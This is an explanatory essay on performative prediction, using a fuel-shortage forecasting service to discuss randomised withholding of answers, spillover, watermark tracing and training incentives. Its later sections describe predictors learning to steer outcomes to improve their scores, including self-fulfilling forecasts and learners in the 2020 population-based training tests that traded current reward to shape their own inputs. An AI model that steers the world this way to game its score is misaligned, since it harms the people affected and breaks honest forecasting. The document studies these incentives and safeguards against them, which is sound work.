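Encouragement designs use the same calculation without withholding anything. Each Monday, the service flips a coin to decide whether to text residents a reminder that they can ask about fuel. Suppose they consult in 50% of weeks without a reminder and 80% of weeks with one, and that every consultation again leads to a warning. The shortage rate will be 0.40 without reminders and 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.46 with them. Dividing the 0.06 difference in shortage rates by the 0.3 difference in consultation rates gives 0.20.

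The reminder changes what happens in only three weeks out of ten, so the standard error is about three times what it would be if the coin decided directly whether a warning went out. Reaching the same precision takes roughly eleven times as many weeks. The estimate is also easily biased. If a text about fuel worries some residents into filling their tanks without asking, and this adds 0.03 to the shortage rate, the calculation gives 0.09 / 0.3 = 0.30 instead of 0.06 / 0.3 = 0.20.

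### Forecasts for actions that nobody takes

Economists and computer scientists found that they also needed randomness when they tried to pay experts for advice. In a decision market, experts forecast the outcome of each available action, the decision maker picks one action, and the experts earn money if their forecasts for that action were accurate. Their forecasts for the other actions are never scored.

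*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can reward lying. In its example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she reports her belief about solar but claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, which she considers the worse investment, and she earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

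In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a market can always make honest forecasts the most profitable if and only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The condition is necessary because no outcome can distinguish two experts who disagree only about an action that the company will never take, so no payment rule can strictly reward both for telling the truth.

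In the other direction, the proof constructs a rule that works, in which the market divides each score by the probability of the action the company took. If d is that probability and s is the ordinary score, the forecast for that action contributes d × (s/d) = s to the expert's expected payment. She can then no longer raise her expected pay by using her forecasts to change the company's choice. This is inverse-propensity weighting again, applied to payments instead of shortages.

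The drawbacks are similar as well. If the company takes an action only 1% of the time, the market has to multiply the score for it by 100. Chen and colleagues show that the market's worst-case loss has no upper limit if an action's probability can come arbitrarily close to zero. The company must also sometimes take an action that forecasters expect to be worse.

Some designs avoid randomising. Chen and colleagues (2014) show that a company can get an honest recommendation from a single expert without it, for a broad class of preferences that includes maximising expected value. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes a method in which the decision maker collects forecasts about a proxy for the outcome and then chooses an action without randomness. For the fuel service, a recommendation such as "don't send the warning" would help the scaffold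 choose, but wouldn't show whether a warning adds 0.02 or 0.2.

These theorems are about experts who want to earn as much as possible, and a well-designed predictor shouldn't be like them. But the same gap in the evidence affects any predictor whose scaffold never withholds a certain kind of warning.

### Hold-out sets and the ethics of withholding

Hospitals face the same problem as the schools that help students with low predictions. If doctors give extra care to patients whom a model scores as at high risk of an emergency, a new model trained on the records can learn that such patients are fairly safe. James Liley and colleagues have studied a remedy called a hold-out set, a random group of patients whose doctors don't see the score. These patients still receive ordinary care, but the old model doesn't influence it. The hospital trains the next version of the model on this group, so the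 new model learns their risk under ordinary care.

A larger hold-out set makes the next model more accurate, but more patients then miss the benefit of the current one. Liley and colleagues look for the size that best balances these effects. As a simple case, suppose each held-out patient loses 1 unit of health by missing the score, and each of the N patients who later rely on a model trained on n held-out patients loses 10/n units through its errors. The total loss is n + 10N/n, which is lowest at n = √(10N). Smaller services therefore have to withhold a larger share. A hospital with 100,000 patients should hold out 1,000 of them, or 1%, while one with 10,000 should hold out about 316, or 3%.

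Erasure withholds individual answers across all users, whereas a hold-out set withholds every score from the same patients for months. Hold-out sets give cleaner data about long-term outcomes because no earlier score has influenced these patients' care, but the burden falls on one group unless the hospital regularly draws a new one.

Withholding warnings is unusually easy to justify ethically for the fuel service. Its warnings cause hoarding, so withholding 1,000 of them would prevent about 200 shortages. An individual subscriber may still be worse off, since she would have liked to fill her tank before the others did.

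Withholding a warning that protects people is much harder to justify. Suppose that 10,000 households ask a service about coming storms, and that a warning lowers a household's chance of an injury from 3% to 1%. Withholding 10% of the warnings would cause an expected 20 additional injuries. Withholding 1% would cause an expected two, but the standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points and the effect is only 2 points, so the developers probably couldn't tell whether the warnings work. A smaller experiment harms fewer people, but the harm is harder to defend if nobody learns anything from it.

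Doctors usually accept random assignment to treatment only when there is real doubt about which option is better. The same standard seems reasonable here. Developers who don't know whether forecasts help people or cause panic have a good reason to withhold some at random. Releasing every forecast without checking isn't obviously the cautious choice. Developers no longer have that reason to withhold a warning once the data show that it prevents injuries.

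The service can also reduce the harm by telling subscribers in advance that it withholds some answers and letting them opt out, though the results then apply only to those who stay in. It can withhold answers only when the predicted danger is small, or delay an answer by a day if a day makes little difference. Exempting the most serious cases leaves the log without overlap for them, because their answers are never withheld. If developers exempt 5% of cases, the average effect on a yes-or-no outcome stays uncertain by 0.05, unless they assume that the exempt cases resemble the others. For storms, accepting that uncertainty is probably better than withholding warnings in the most serious cases.

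## Influence that consultation tags miss

In the town's log, a week is untagged if residents received no warning from the service. They may still have acted on a warning that a subscriber in another town passed on. Spillover is this influence of an answer on cases recorded as having no consultation. It can distort the results of erasure even if the scaffold makes every draw correctly and logs every probability.

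### How influence gets around the log

The simplest route is retelling, as when a subscriber tells a neighbour or a newspaper prints the forecast, and people act on an answer that the service never sent them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that news of predictions spreads by word of mouth and on social media, and that people may then compare their predictions with others'. A student whose school predicts a 60% chance that she will graduate may lose heart, or try harder, when she hears that her friend got 90%. The friend's prediction then affects her, but her own record doesn't include it.

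A forecast can affect people who have never heard of it by changing prices. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite research on how house price predictions from Zillow, a US property website, affect sale prices. If a prediction raises the sale price of one house, an agent valuing the house next door will probably use that sale as a comparison, even if nobody looked up the prediction for the second house. The fuel service's forecasts could have a similar indirect effect through the wholesale price, or through the stock at a depot that supplies several towns.

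Other AI systems can learn from the answers. If a rival's chatbot trains on web pages that quote Version 3's forecasts, it can give a resident forecasts based on them even in a week when Version 3 gives none. Some developers may copy answers deliberately. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. Even if Anthropic tagged all of those exchanges as consultations, the tags wouldn't show which of a rival's later answers derive from them.

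Residents can also act on a forecast before it exists. After a year with the service, they know that a late tanker usually means a warning, so some fill up on Sunday when they see the empty depot. If the scaffold withholds Monday's answer, the log records the week as unconsulted, even though people hoarded because of the service. Students who learn that a school's predictor gives weight to attendance may likewise attend more often, whatever prediction they receive.

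Over several years, repeated answers may change how people talk and what they believe. Residents who hear about supply risks every Monday may come to think of their town as a place that runs out of fuel, and keep their tanks full out of a habit that withholding one warning won't change.

A service can also change behaviour by existing. The depot's manager might keep a smaller reserve because he trusts the service to warn him of trouble. That raises the risk every week, even when nobody asks about fuel, and no single answer causes the increase.

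Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model. D(θ) covers all of these routes because it assumes nothing about the mechanism, but it describes only their combined result. In its basic form, it also assumes that a given model always leads to the same data, however long people have been using it. That can't be right if habits and reserves change gradually.

### What hearsay does to a perfect experiment

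Suppose two neighbouring towns both use the service. In weeks when residents of both ask about fuel, the scaffold tosses a separate coin for each town to decide whether to send the warning. As in the erasure experiment, the chance of a shortage is 0.42 if residents hear no warning and 0.62 if they hear one. Commuters carry any warning to the other town, where it has its full effect. Hearing a warning twice has no further effect.

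When the scaffold withholds one town's warning, the neighbouring town still gets a warning half of the time. The shortage rate in withheld weeks is therefore 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.52. The rate in warned weeks is still 0.62, so the measured effect of a warning is 0.10, half of the true 0.20. This error occurs even though the coins were fair and the log is accurate, and collecting more weeks of data would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

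An analyst who knew that hearsay reached half of the withheld weeks could correct for it by dividing 0.10 by 1 − 0.5, which gives 0.20. But the log doesn't record hearsay, so she would have to survey residents to find out. If she doesn't, a guardrail that uses her uncorrected figure and blocks any warning adding more than 0.15 will allow this one.

Spillover can also make the measured effect too large. Suppose people in warned towns buy so much fuel that the regional price rises, and drivers in towns without a warning put off filling their tanks, making shortages there less likely. The table compares this case with others, assuming for illustration that the price rise lowers the risk by 0.05 and that the depot's smaller reserve raises it by 0.05.

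| Spillover | Shortage rate, answer withheld | Shortage rate, warning sent | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Hearsay reaches half of the withheld weeks | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Higher prices reduce buying in withheld weeks | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Depot keeps a smaller reserve in all weeks | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

The measured effect is too small when spillover pushes withheld cases in the same direction as the answer, and too large when it pushes them the other way. In the last row, the spillover is the same in both groups and cancels out. The measured 0.20 is then the correct effect of one more warning, but the service as a whole adds 0.25 in a warned week. The withheld weeks don't show what would happen without the service.

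An experiment can find a large effect where there is no overall benefit. For example, a school might have a fixed number of tutoring hours and students who each have a 0.70 chance of graduating. It flags half of the students at random and moves tutoring hours to them from the others. If flagged students then graduate at a rate of 0.80 and the others at 0.60, the experiment finds an effect of 0.20, although the same number of students graduate as before.

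### Changing one answer or all of them

These examples break the assumption that the treatment of one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. Statisticians call this no interference, and it is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption. The formulas for adjustment and for erasure both rely on no interference.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues express the problem as an inequality. With interference, in general,

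E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(f = f_new)] ≠ E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(Ŷᵢ = f_new(x))].

On the left, a developer deploys a new predictor, f_new, and everyone's predictions change. On the right, only person i receives the new prediction. Without interference, the two sides would be equal in the model, and developers could work out the effect of a new predictor by adding up its effects on individuals.

To see the size of the gap, they use a model in which a person's outcome is

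Yᵢ = g(Xᵢ) + αŶᵢ + βGᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the average prediction among that person's neighbours. Let α be 0.2 and β be 0.1, and suppose that a student's prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.8. If nobody else's prediction changes, her chance of graduating rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If her friends' predictions rise by the same amount, it rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. An experiment that changes one prediction at a time misses a third of the effect of switching the whole school to the new predictor.

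An ordinary log can do better here. Friends tend to be alike, so they tend to get similar predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if a person's own prediction always equals the average among their neighbours, a model fitted to the log learns the combined coefficient of 0.3, provided the effect is identifiable. That is the right figure for a new predictor that also treats friends alike. But the model would overstate the effect of changing one student's prediction, because the log can't show how much of the 0.3 comes from friends.

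### Recording exposure and silencing whole groups

One remedy is to record what people could have heard from others. An exposure mapping is a rule that reduces everyone else's answers to a short summary, such as Gᵢ above. In the two-town example, the summary is whether the neighbouring town got a warning, and the analyst can split the withheld weeks accordingly. The shortage rate is 0.42 in those weeks when the neighbouring town got no warning and 0.62 in those when it did.

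The mapping has to match how influence travels. If residents get their news from cousins 50 miles away, a mapping based on neighbouring towns will miss that influence. The log may also contain no unexposed cases. If a scaffold sends 90% of its warnings, drawing separately for each town, then all ten neighbours of a given town will go without a warning in only one week out of ten billion, on average.

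Developers can create unexposed cases by randomising whole groups. They might choose some regions at random to receive no warnings, then toss a coin for each town in the other regions to decide whether it gets one. Hudgens and Halloran, two biostatisticians, worked out how to analyse such two-stage experiments. In the regions with no warnings, the shortage rate would be 0.42. If hearsay reaches half of the withheld cases in the other regions, the rates there would again be 0.52 without a warning and 0.62 with one. The analyst can then attribute 0.52 − 0.42 = 0.10 to spillover and another 0.10 to receiving a warning directly.

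This works only if warnings don't cross regional borders. It also needs more data, because towns in the same region share suppliers and strikes. If shortages in any two towns of a region have a correlation of just 0.05, 50 towns give about as much information as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 14 independent ones. The silent regions also go without the service entirely, which would be hard to defend for storm warnings.

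If a national newspaper prints every forecast, there may be no separate regions to compare. Developers can then switch the whole service on and off, choosing the periods at random. The main difficulty is that effects carry over from one period to the next. Residents who hoarded last week start this week with full tanks, so the first week without forecasts will have fewer shortages than a town without the service would. Dropping the first week of each four-week period would deal with the full tanks but discard a quarter of the data. It wouldn't deal with beliefs that took years to form, or with a depot manager who keeps his reserve low because he knows the service will be back next month.

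### Several oracles with separate draws

All of these designs assume that one developer controls every forecast people hear. Suppose two developers each run a counterfactual oracle for the same town. Each independently erases a random 10% of its answers and trains only on the weeks when it erased one. In nine out of ten of those weeks, residents still read the other oracle's forecast.

For example, suppose the chance of a shortage is 0.30 if neither oracle publishes a forecast. A published forecast of p adds 0.5p, because higher forecasts cause more hoarding. Oracle B first publishes 0.30. In the weeks when oracle A erases its answer, the shortage rate is then 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.435, so A learns to forecast 0.435. That raises the rate in B's erased weeks to 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.435 = 0.496. Both forecasts keep rising and converge to 0.30 / (1 − 0.45) = 0.545.

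This is far from 0.30, the value if no oracle were consulted, and close to 0.60, which would be a self-fulfilling forecast if a single oracle published it (0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60). Erasure was meant to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If the developers erase only 1% of the oracles' answers, the forecasts settle even closer to 0.60, at 0.594. Neither oracle gains anything by influencing the town, and each one's forecast is accurate for the weeks it trains on.

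The developers could solve this by sharing a random draw, so that both oracles go silent in the same weeks. With separate draws, both are silent in only 1% of weeks, and three oracles would all be silent in 0.1%. Sharing logs would let each developer identify the weeks when all the oracles were silent and use them for training. Competitors may not want to do either, since users who find one service silent will probably ask another, and a developer who refuses to join gains those users. A shared draw also doesn't remove the influence of chatbots and newspaper columnists that never go silent.

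### Data from before deployment

A developer can get a baseline without anyone's cooperation by using outcomes from before the service opened, when no answer had influenced them by any route. But the baseline gets out of date.

The town had shortages in 30% of weeks before the service opened. Suppose a second depot later reduces the share of weeks with supply trouble from 50% to 40%, and residents' habits stay the same. The yearly shortage rate with the service is then 0.4 × 0.66 + 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.35. Without the service, it would be 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.26, so the service adds 0.09. Comparing 0.35 with the old rate of 0.30 gives only 0.05, because the old rate predates the second depot.

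Analysts can update an old baseline with a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of cases that the system hasn't affected. They choose the weights so that the mix matches the affected case before deployment, then use it to estimate what would have happened afterwards without the system. For the town, the mix might consist of other towns without a forecasting service.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to test whether ChatGPT has changed how people speak. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", much more than people did. When such a word spreads in writing, people may just be pasting the model's text, so the study examines podcasts instead. An enlarged version covers 824,634 episodes from 2017 to April 2026 that a trained classifier identified as unscripted.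 Each word's synthetic control combines words that ChatGPT didn't favour but whose popularity followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% interval 22% to 63%). The figure for business podcasts was 31%, while sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis assuming an earlier release, they found no comparable rise.

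The increase in "delve" didn't last. By the end of the data, its use in science and technology podcasts was 15% below the control. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid a word they associated with AI, and that newer OpenAI models also used it less. An analyst who kept subtracting the influence measured in 2024 would now be correcting in the wrong direction.

The synthetic control is vulnerable to spillover. If ChatGPT also changed how often people use the comparison words, the baseline is wrong. Yakura and colleagues excluded the closest synonyms but acknowledge that they can't rule out spillover.

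Their experiment with 496 volunteers gives firmer evidence about individuals. The volunteers played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 volunteers noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The researchers assigned the synonyms at random, so the difference must come from the chatbot, although a single session can't show how long the effect lasts. A log of the game would contain the chatbot's words but not the ones the volunteers used later.

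Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words from 17 podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms showed no significant change. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the larger study's estimate, but the increase wasn't statistically significant because the word is so rare (roughly 32 uses before and 47 after). Many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues had no synthetic control and leave open whether AI caused the increase. The larger study also tested earlier release dates, and the results make an existing trend a less likely explanation.

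There is more evidence for writing and prepared talks, but it is harder to interpret. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found words typical of language models becoming more frequent in both abstracts and talks at machine learning conferences. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words overused by AI have spread in news articles, while matched comparison words have not. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that researchers used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. These findings mix pasted text with changes in people's own habits. Both are a problem for a developer collecting training data, because neither comes with a consultation tag.

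All of these studies count words. They show that AI can influence how people speak when they aren't using it, but not that it changes what they believe or affects outcomes such as fuel shortages.

### Traces in models trained on another model's text

Developers have a better chance of tracing influence when it passes through another AI system. They can add a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few words select part of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours words from that part. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can test for the pattern.

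Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark. They trained a small language model on 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers from another model, and varied the share that was watermarked. When they could inspect the trained model's raw predictions, a 5% share was enough to detect the watermark, with a test result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. When they could only read its output, they needed about 10%. Without a watermark, detection worked only if they had the model itself and knew which texts it might have learned from. A few thousand fuel forecasts in a large web archive would make up far less than 5% of it.

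Later tests are more sensitive. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect model's text with text that the original model generates under its real key and under many decoy keys. The test was run on 1,200 models trained on a larger model's mathematical reasoning, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token (a word or part of a word) and 45% when it depended on three. The method of Sander and colleagues detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. A developer can weaken the new test by training the copy further on clean data, even though the pattern remains in the model's parameters.

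Influence doesn't require copied sentences. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned only from the numerical scores another model gave its answers. This still left a detectable mark on the form of its answers and on how it solved problems. The finding matters for a forecasting service, whose answers are often just numbers.

Such tests could soon be useful outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models will watermark their text, and that several other major providers are doing the same to comply with the EU's AI Act. A positive test would show a developer that another system had learned from its model's answers, which no consultation tag records, but not how many outcomes that system went on to affect. A watermark also depends on the exact sequence of words, so it is lost when a subscriber tells her colleagues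 in her own words that there is a 60% chance of a shortage.

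## What training rewards when a model can predict its own influence

If the developers keep a complete log and withhold answers at random, their next predictor may learn quite accurately that a warning raises the probability of a shortage by 0.20. Sceptics worry about this knowledge because a system could use it to steer the town.

Training favours steering only if the predictor's score improves when its answer changes the world. We can check this separately for each kind of training signal.

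### Four ways to score the same forecast

In the earlier example with published forecasts, the chance of a shortage is 0.30 without a published forecast, and publishing a forecast of p adds 0.5p. The resulting chance, g(p) = 0.30 + 0.5p, is the town's reaction function. The developers measure error as the average of (p − Y)², where Y is 1 in a week with a shortage and 0 in any other week. Even a perfectly informed forecaster has some error, but less when the outcome is nearly certain.

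| Outcomes used for scoring | Shortage rate | Error of 0.30 | Error of 0.60 | Error of 1.00 | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed records from before the service opened | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Weeks that followed the forecast's own release | 0.30 + 0.5p | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Weeks in which the scaffold erased the forecast | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
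| Records from a predecessor that announced 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

When the new predictor is trained on fixed records, its forecasts can't change what the clerk wrote down years ago, so training doesn't reward a forecast for making next year more predictable. The same is true of erased weeks, provided that residents don't hear the forecast some other way.

Scoring on the weeks after release instead favours a forecast of 1.00. Announcing it causes so much hoarding that shortages occur in 80% of weeks, and an outcome that common is easy to predict. This forecast is wrong by 0.20, and it causes many more shortages than a forecast of 0.30 would. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that the best-scoring forecast is usually one that the forecaster would no longer believe after announcing it.

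In the last row, the predecessor's forecasts raised the shortage rate to 0.45, so training favours a forecast of 0.45. Training doesn't reward the new predictor for causing anything, but the forecast it learns still reflects its predecessor's influence. If tags in the records show that residents had heard a forecast of 0.30 in those weeks, the developers needn't penalise a predictor for saying that the rate would be 0.30 without any forecast.

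Only the second set-up favours steering, and it does so with or without tags.

### Moving towards an outcome or choosing by results

Even when developers score forecasts on the weeks after release, some training methods ignore the benefit of steering. The average error of a released forecast is p² − 2p·g(p) + g(p). As p rises, this error changes at the rate

2(p − g(p)) + (1 − 2p)·g′(p),

where g′(p) is how fast the chance of a shortage rises with the forecast. The first term moves the forecast towards the true rate. The second exists only because the forecast changes that rate. They correspond to what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. At p = 0.60, the first term is zero and the second is (1 − 1.2) × 0.5 = −0.10, so a higher forecast would still have a smaller error.

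Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the model slightly to reduce its error on each recorded outcome. It treats that outcome as fixed, so it uses only the first term, and the forecast stops at 0.60. Methods that compare whole versions of the model by their results use both terms. Reinforcement learning uses both if the reward is accuracy after release, as does a developer who runs two versions and keeps the more accurate one. *Performative Power* (2022) shows that a firm that optimises its results after deployment does at least as well, by its own measure, as one that treats the data as fixed.

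Choosing forecasts by their results works even if the predictor doesn't understand its influence, but it is slow. A developer comparing forecasts of 0.30 and 1.00 would need about 160 weeks with each before the difference in error, 0.07, was twice its standard error. A system that had learned g from tagged logs could calculate the better forecast immediately. Tags therefore don't create pressure to steer, but they could let a system under that pressure steer much sooner.

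*Joint Scoring Rules* suggests using zero-sum competition between predictors to remove the pressure to make the world easier to predict. If each predictor earns only its own score minus its rival's, a more predictable world raises both scores equally and leaves their rewards unchanged.

### The 2020 experiments

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners exploit such opportunities when nobody intends them to. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. They call an incentive to do this present when doing so would improve the algorithm's performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour however long it trained, and revealed if it would. In the fuel example, scoring on the weeks after release makes the incentive present,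 gradient descent leaves it hidden, and choosing between versions reveals it.

The first test asks a learner to predict two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting that high adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier. A learner fails the test if it makes this trade.

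The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating would mean it had learned to give up current reward to improve its own future circumstances.

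Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many of these learners failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, although the researchers hadn't changed the measure of performance. In the first test, selection produced steering even though each learner consisted of just two adjustable numbers and so couldn't contain a model of its own influence.

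Some learners failed even when replacement happened after every round, which leaves no time to collect a later benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it is receiving the reward for its previous move. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, can misattribute reward in this way without any competition between learners. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only when the researchers gave it a particular starting state and an artificial first memory. This is confounding again, and better records would have removed it, because a learner that could see its previous move would find that defecting earned more reward in every case. In this test, something like a consultation tag would have prevented the behaviour that sceptics fear tags will encourage.

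The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that the benefit of an investment goes to whichever learner arrives next. In both tests, this reduced failures to near the level of ordinary learners, except in small populations with very frequent replacement, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused more change than others with the same accuracy, while below 60% they caused less. Swapping probably failed because the copies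 of the service grew different from each other, so what worked in one could be wrong in the next. The researchers built the effects on readers into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can amplify them but not how large they are on real news sites.

Later researchers used the idea of auto-induced shift more than the 2020 tests for it. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists this shift among the reasons why training data can fail to match real conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) takes nearly the opposite approach and presents algorithms that deliberately minimise error after deployment, including the part that comes from changing the data. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) studies language models trained repeatedly on generated text. The models' political lean could grow, shrink or reverse, depending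 on the lean of the original human text. That experiment measures drift, whereas the 2020 tests measure whether a learner exploits drift to improve its score. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of those tests on large language models.

### The ban on rewarding consequences

The design by Bengio and colleagues includes a rule that is meant to exclude this kind of selection. Under the rule, the training objective, the way training updates the predictor, and the choice of which checkpoint (saved version) to keep may not rank a predictor "because of the realized, predicted, or desired downstream consequences of deploying its answers".

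The rule needs to cover checkpoints as well as gradients because population-based training selects among saved versions of a model. The word "predicted" is also needed, because without it developers could simulate the town's reaction and select on that.

The rule still lets developers train a predictor to forecast consequences. They can penalise it for predicting that a warning adds 0.4 when the data imply 0.2, but they can't favour it because its warnings lead to more predictable weeks. Lu and Bengio (2026) write in *AI Safety* that the predictor can forecast how an action might change the world, but causing the change doesn't raise its training score.

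By contrast, LawZero argues that developers train today's assistants to please people, which rewards the assistants for the effects of what they write. Using residents' ratings of the fuel service's forecasts as a training signal would seem to break the rule, even if no one checked whether the pumps ran dry. Bengio and colleagues also warn that training the predictor on feedback about the results of its own interactions with the world would bring back the selection pressure they want to exclude.

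The design blocks the learning signal at two points. The first is the deployed answer, and no signal may pass back through it into the predictor. In the formula for the fuel example, this removes the second term, (1 − 2p)·g′(p).

The second block separates beliefs about the past from forecasts of the future. Bengio and colleagues suggest an objective of the form

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

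Here D is the dataset, Q_past covers the predictor's explanations of the data, and Q_future covers its forecasts, including those about consequences. The stop-gradient, sg, makes the training program treat Q_past as a constant in the second part.

For example, the records may show that warnings add 0.2 while the predictor forecasts that next Monday's warning will add 0.4. Training should correct the forecast to match the records. Without the stop-gradient, training could also reduce the mismatch by distorting what the predictor has learned from past warnings.

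Bengio and colleagues haven't shown that this construction satisfies the stricter, mathematical version of their requirement. The separation would also be only approximate in practice if one neural network gives both kinds of answer, because correcting a forecast changes some of the parameters behind the explanations.

### A symmetry test

The mathematical version compares futures that look equally likely in advance. Take two possible futures with the same past, in one of which a coin lands heads and in the other tails. A permitted swap, σ, exchanges such futures without changing the past or any of the prior probabilities. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

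Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every question y, every context x and every permitted swap. Training is consequence-invariant if relabelling the futures leaves the probability of each training step unchanged. A training rule that rewarded predictors for bringing about heads would fail, because it would treat a predictor that led to heads differently from its mirror image that led to tails.

The exact Bayesian posterior passes this test. A partly trained predictor probably won't, because its errors are uneven, so Bengio and colleagues require only that the training process and its objective pass. They acknowledge that outsiders would find this hard to certify from a system's answers.

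The main example is a counter that moves one step left or right each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the released forecast of that chance, except that the chance can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4. Any forecast within that range is correct once released. Requiring accuracy therefore barely constrains the predictor, which could steer the counter while always being right.

Swapping left and right shows what symmetry adds. If z is the counter's position, a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

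Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

A consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 3/4 at position +3 must therefore forecast 1/4 at −3. To bring the counter to +10 from any starting position, a predictor would need to forecast 3/4 at both positions, so no consequence-invariant predictor can do it.

Bengio and colleagues state that the symmetry doesn't stop a predictor from steering towards zero by forecasting 3/4 on the left and 1/4 on the right, because zero is its own mirror image. They add that the strength of the protection depends on how many swaps turn the target into a distinct alternative that the system's language can describe, but they don't analyse this.

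The mirror swap can also miss steering towards predictability, because such steering has no preferred direction. If developers scored each forecast on the step it caused, a predictor that always gave 3/4, or always gave 1/4, would have an average squared error of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for one that always gave 1/2. The score therefore rewards pushing the counter, but it treats left and right exactly alike, so the mirror swap doesn't reveal the problem. The plainly worded ban does exclude this score. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between the ban and the symmetry for future work, and this case suggests that developers shouldn't rely on the symmetry alone.

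### Choosing between training runs

After a run ends, the effects of the predictor's answers may enter the next dataset as ordinary records, and somebody decides which predictor to keep. The introduction to the 2026 paper rules out letting deployment outcomes influence the choice of future predictors, but the formal requirement covers only the training of a single predictor. A company that tries two versions in different towns and keeps the more accurate one is using a very slow form of population-based training.

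Suppose a company trains two versions a year on the latest untagged records. Because training is partly random, one version forecasts 0.05 above the shortage rate in the records and the other 0.05 below. In the fuel example, the average error of a released forecast p is 0.30 − 0.1p, so the higher forecast tends to have the lower error, and the company keeps that version. Retraining alone would move the forecasts towards 0.60. With this yearly selection, they settle at 0.70, the solution of p = 0.30 + 0.5p + 0.05, and shortages occur in 65% of weeks. This happens even though each training run obeyed the ban and nobody at the company wanted more shortages.

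This effect is hard to distinguish from noise because the errors of the two versions differ by only 0.01. A company would need about 1,800 weeks of data from each version to detect the difference reliably. One town would take 35 years to provide 1,800 weeks of data, but a service in several hundred towns could collect enough in months if shortages in different towns were independent.

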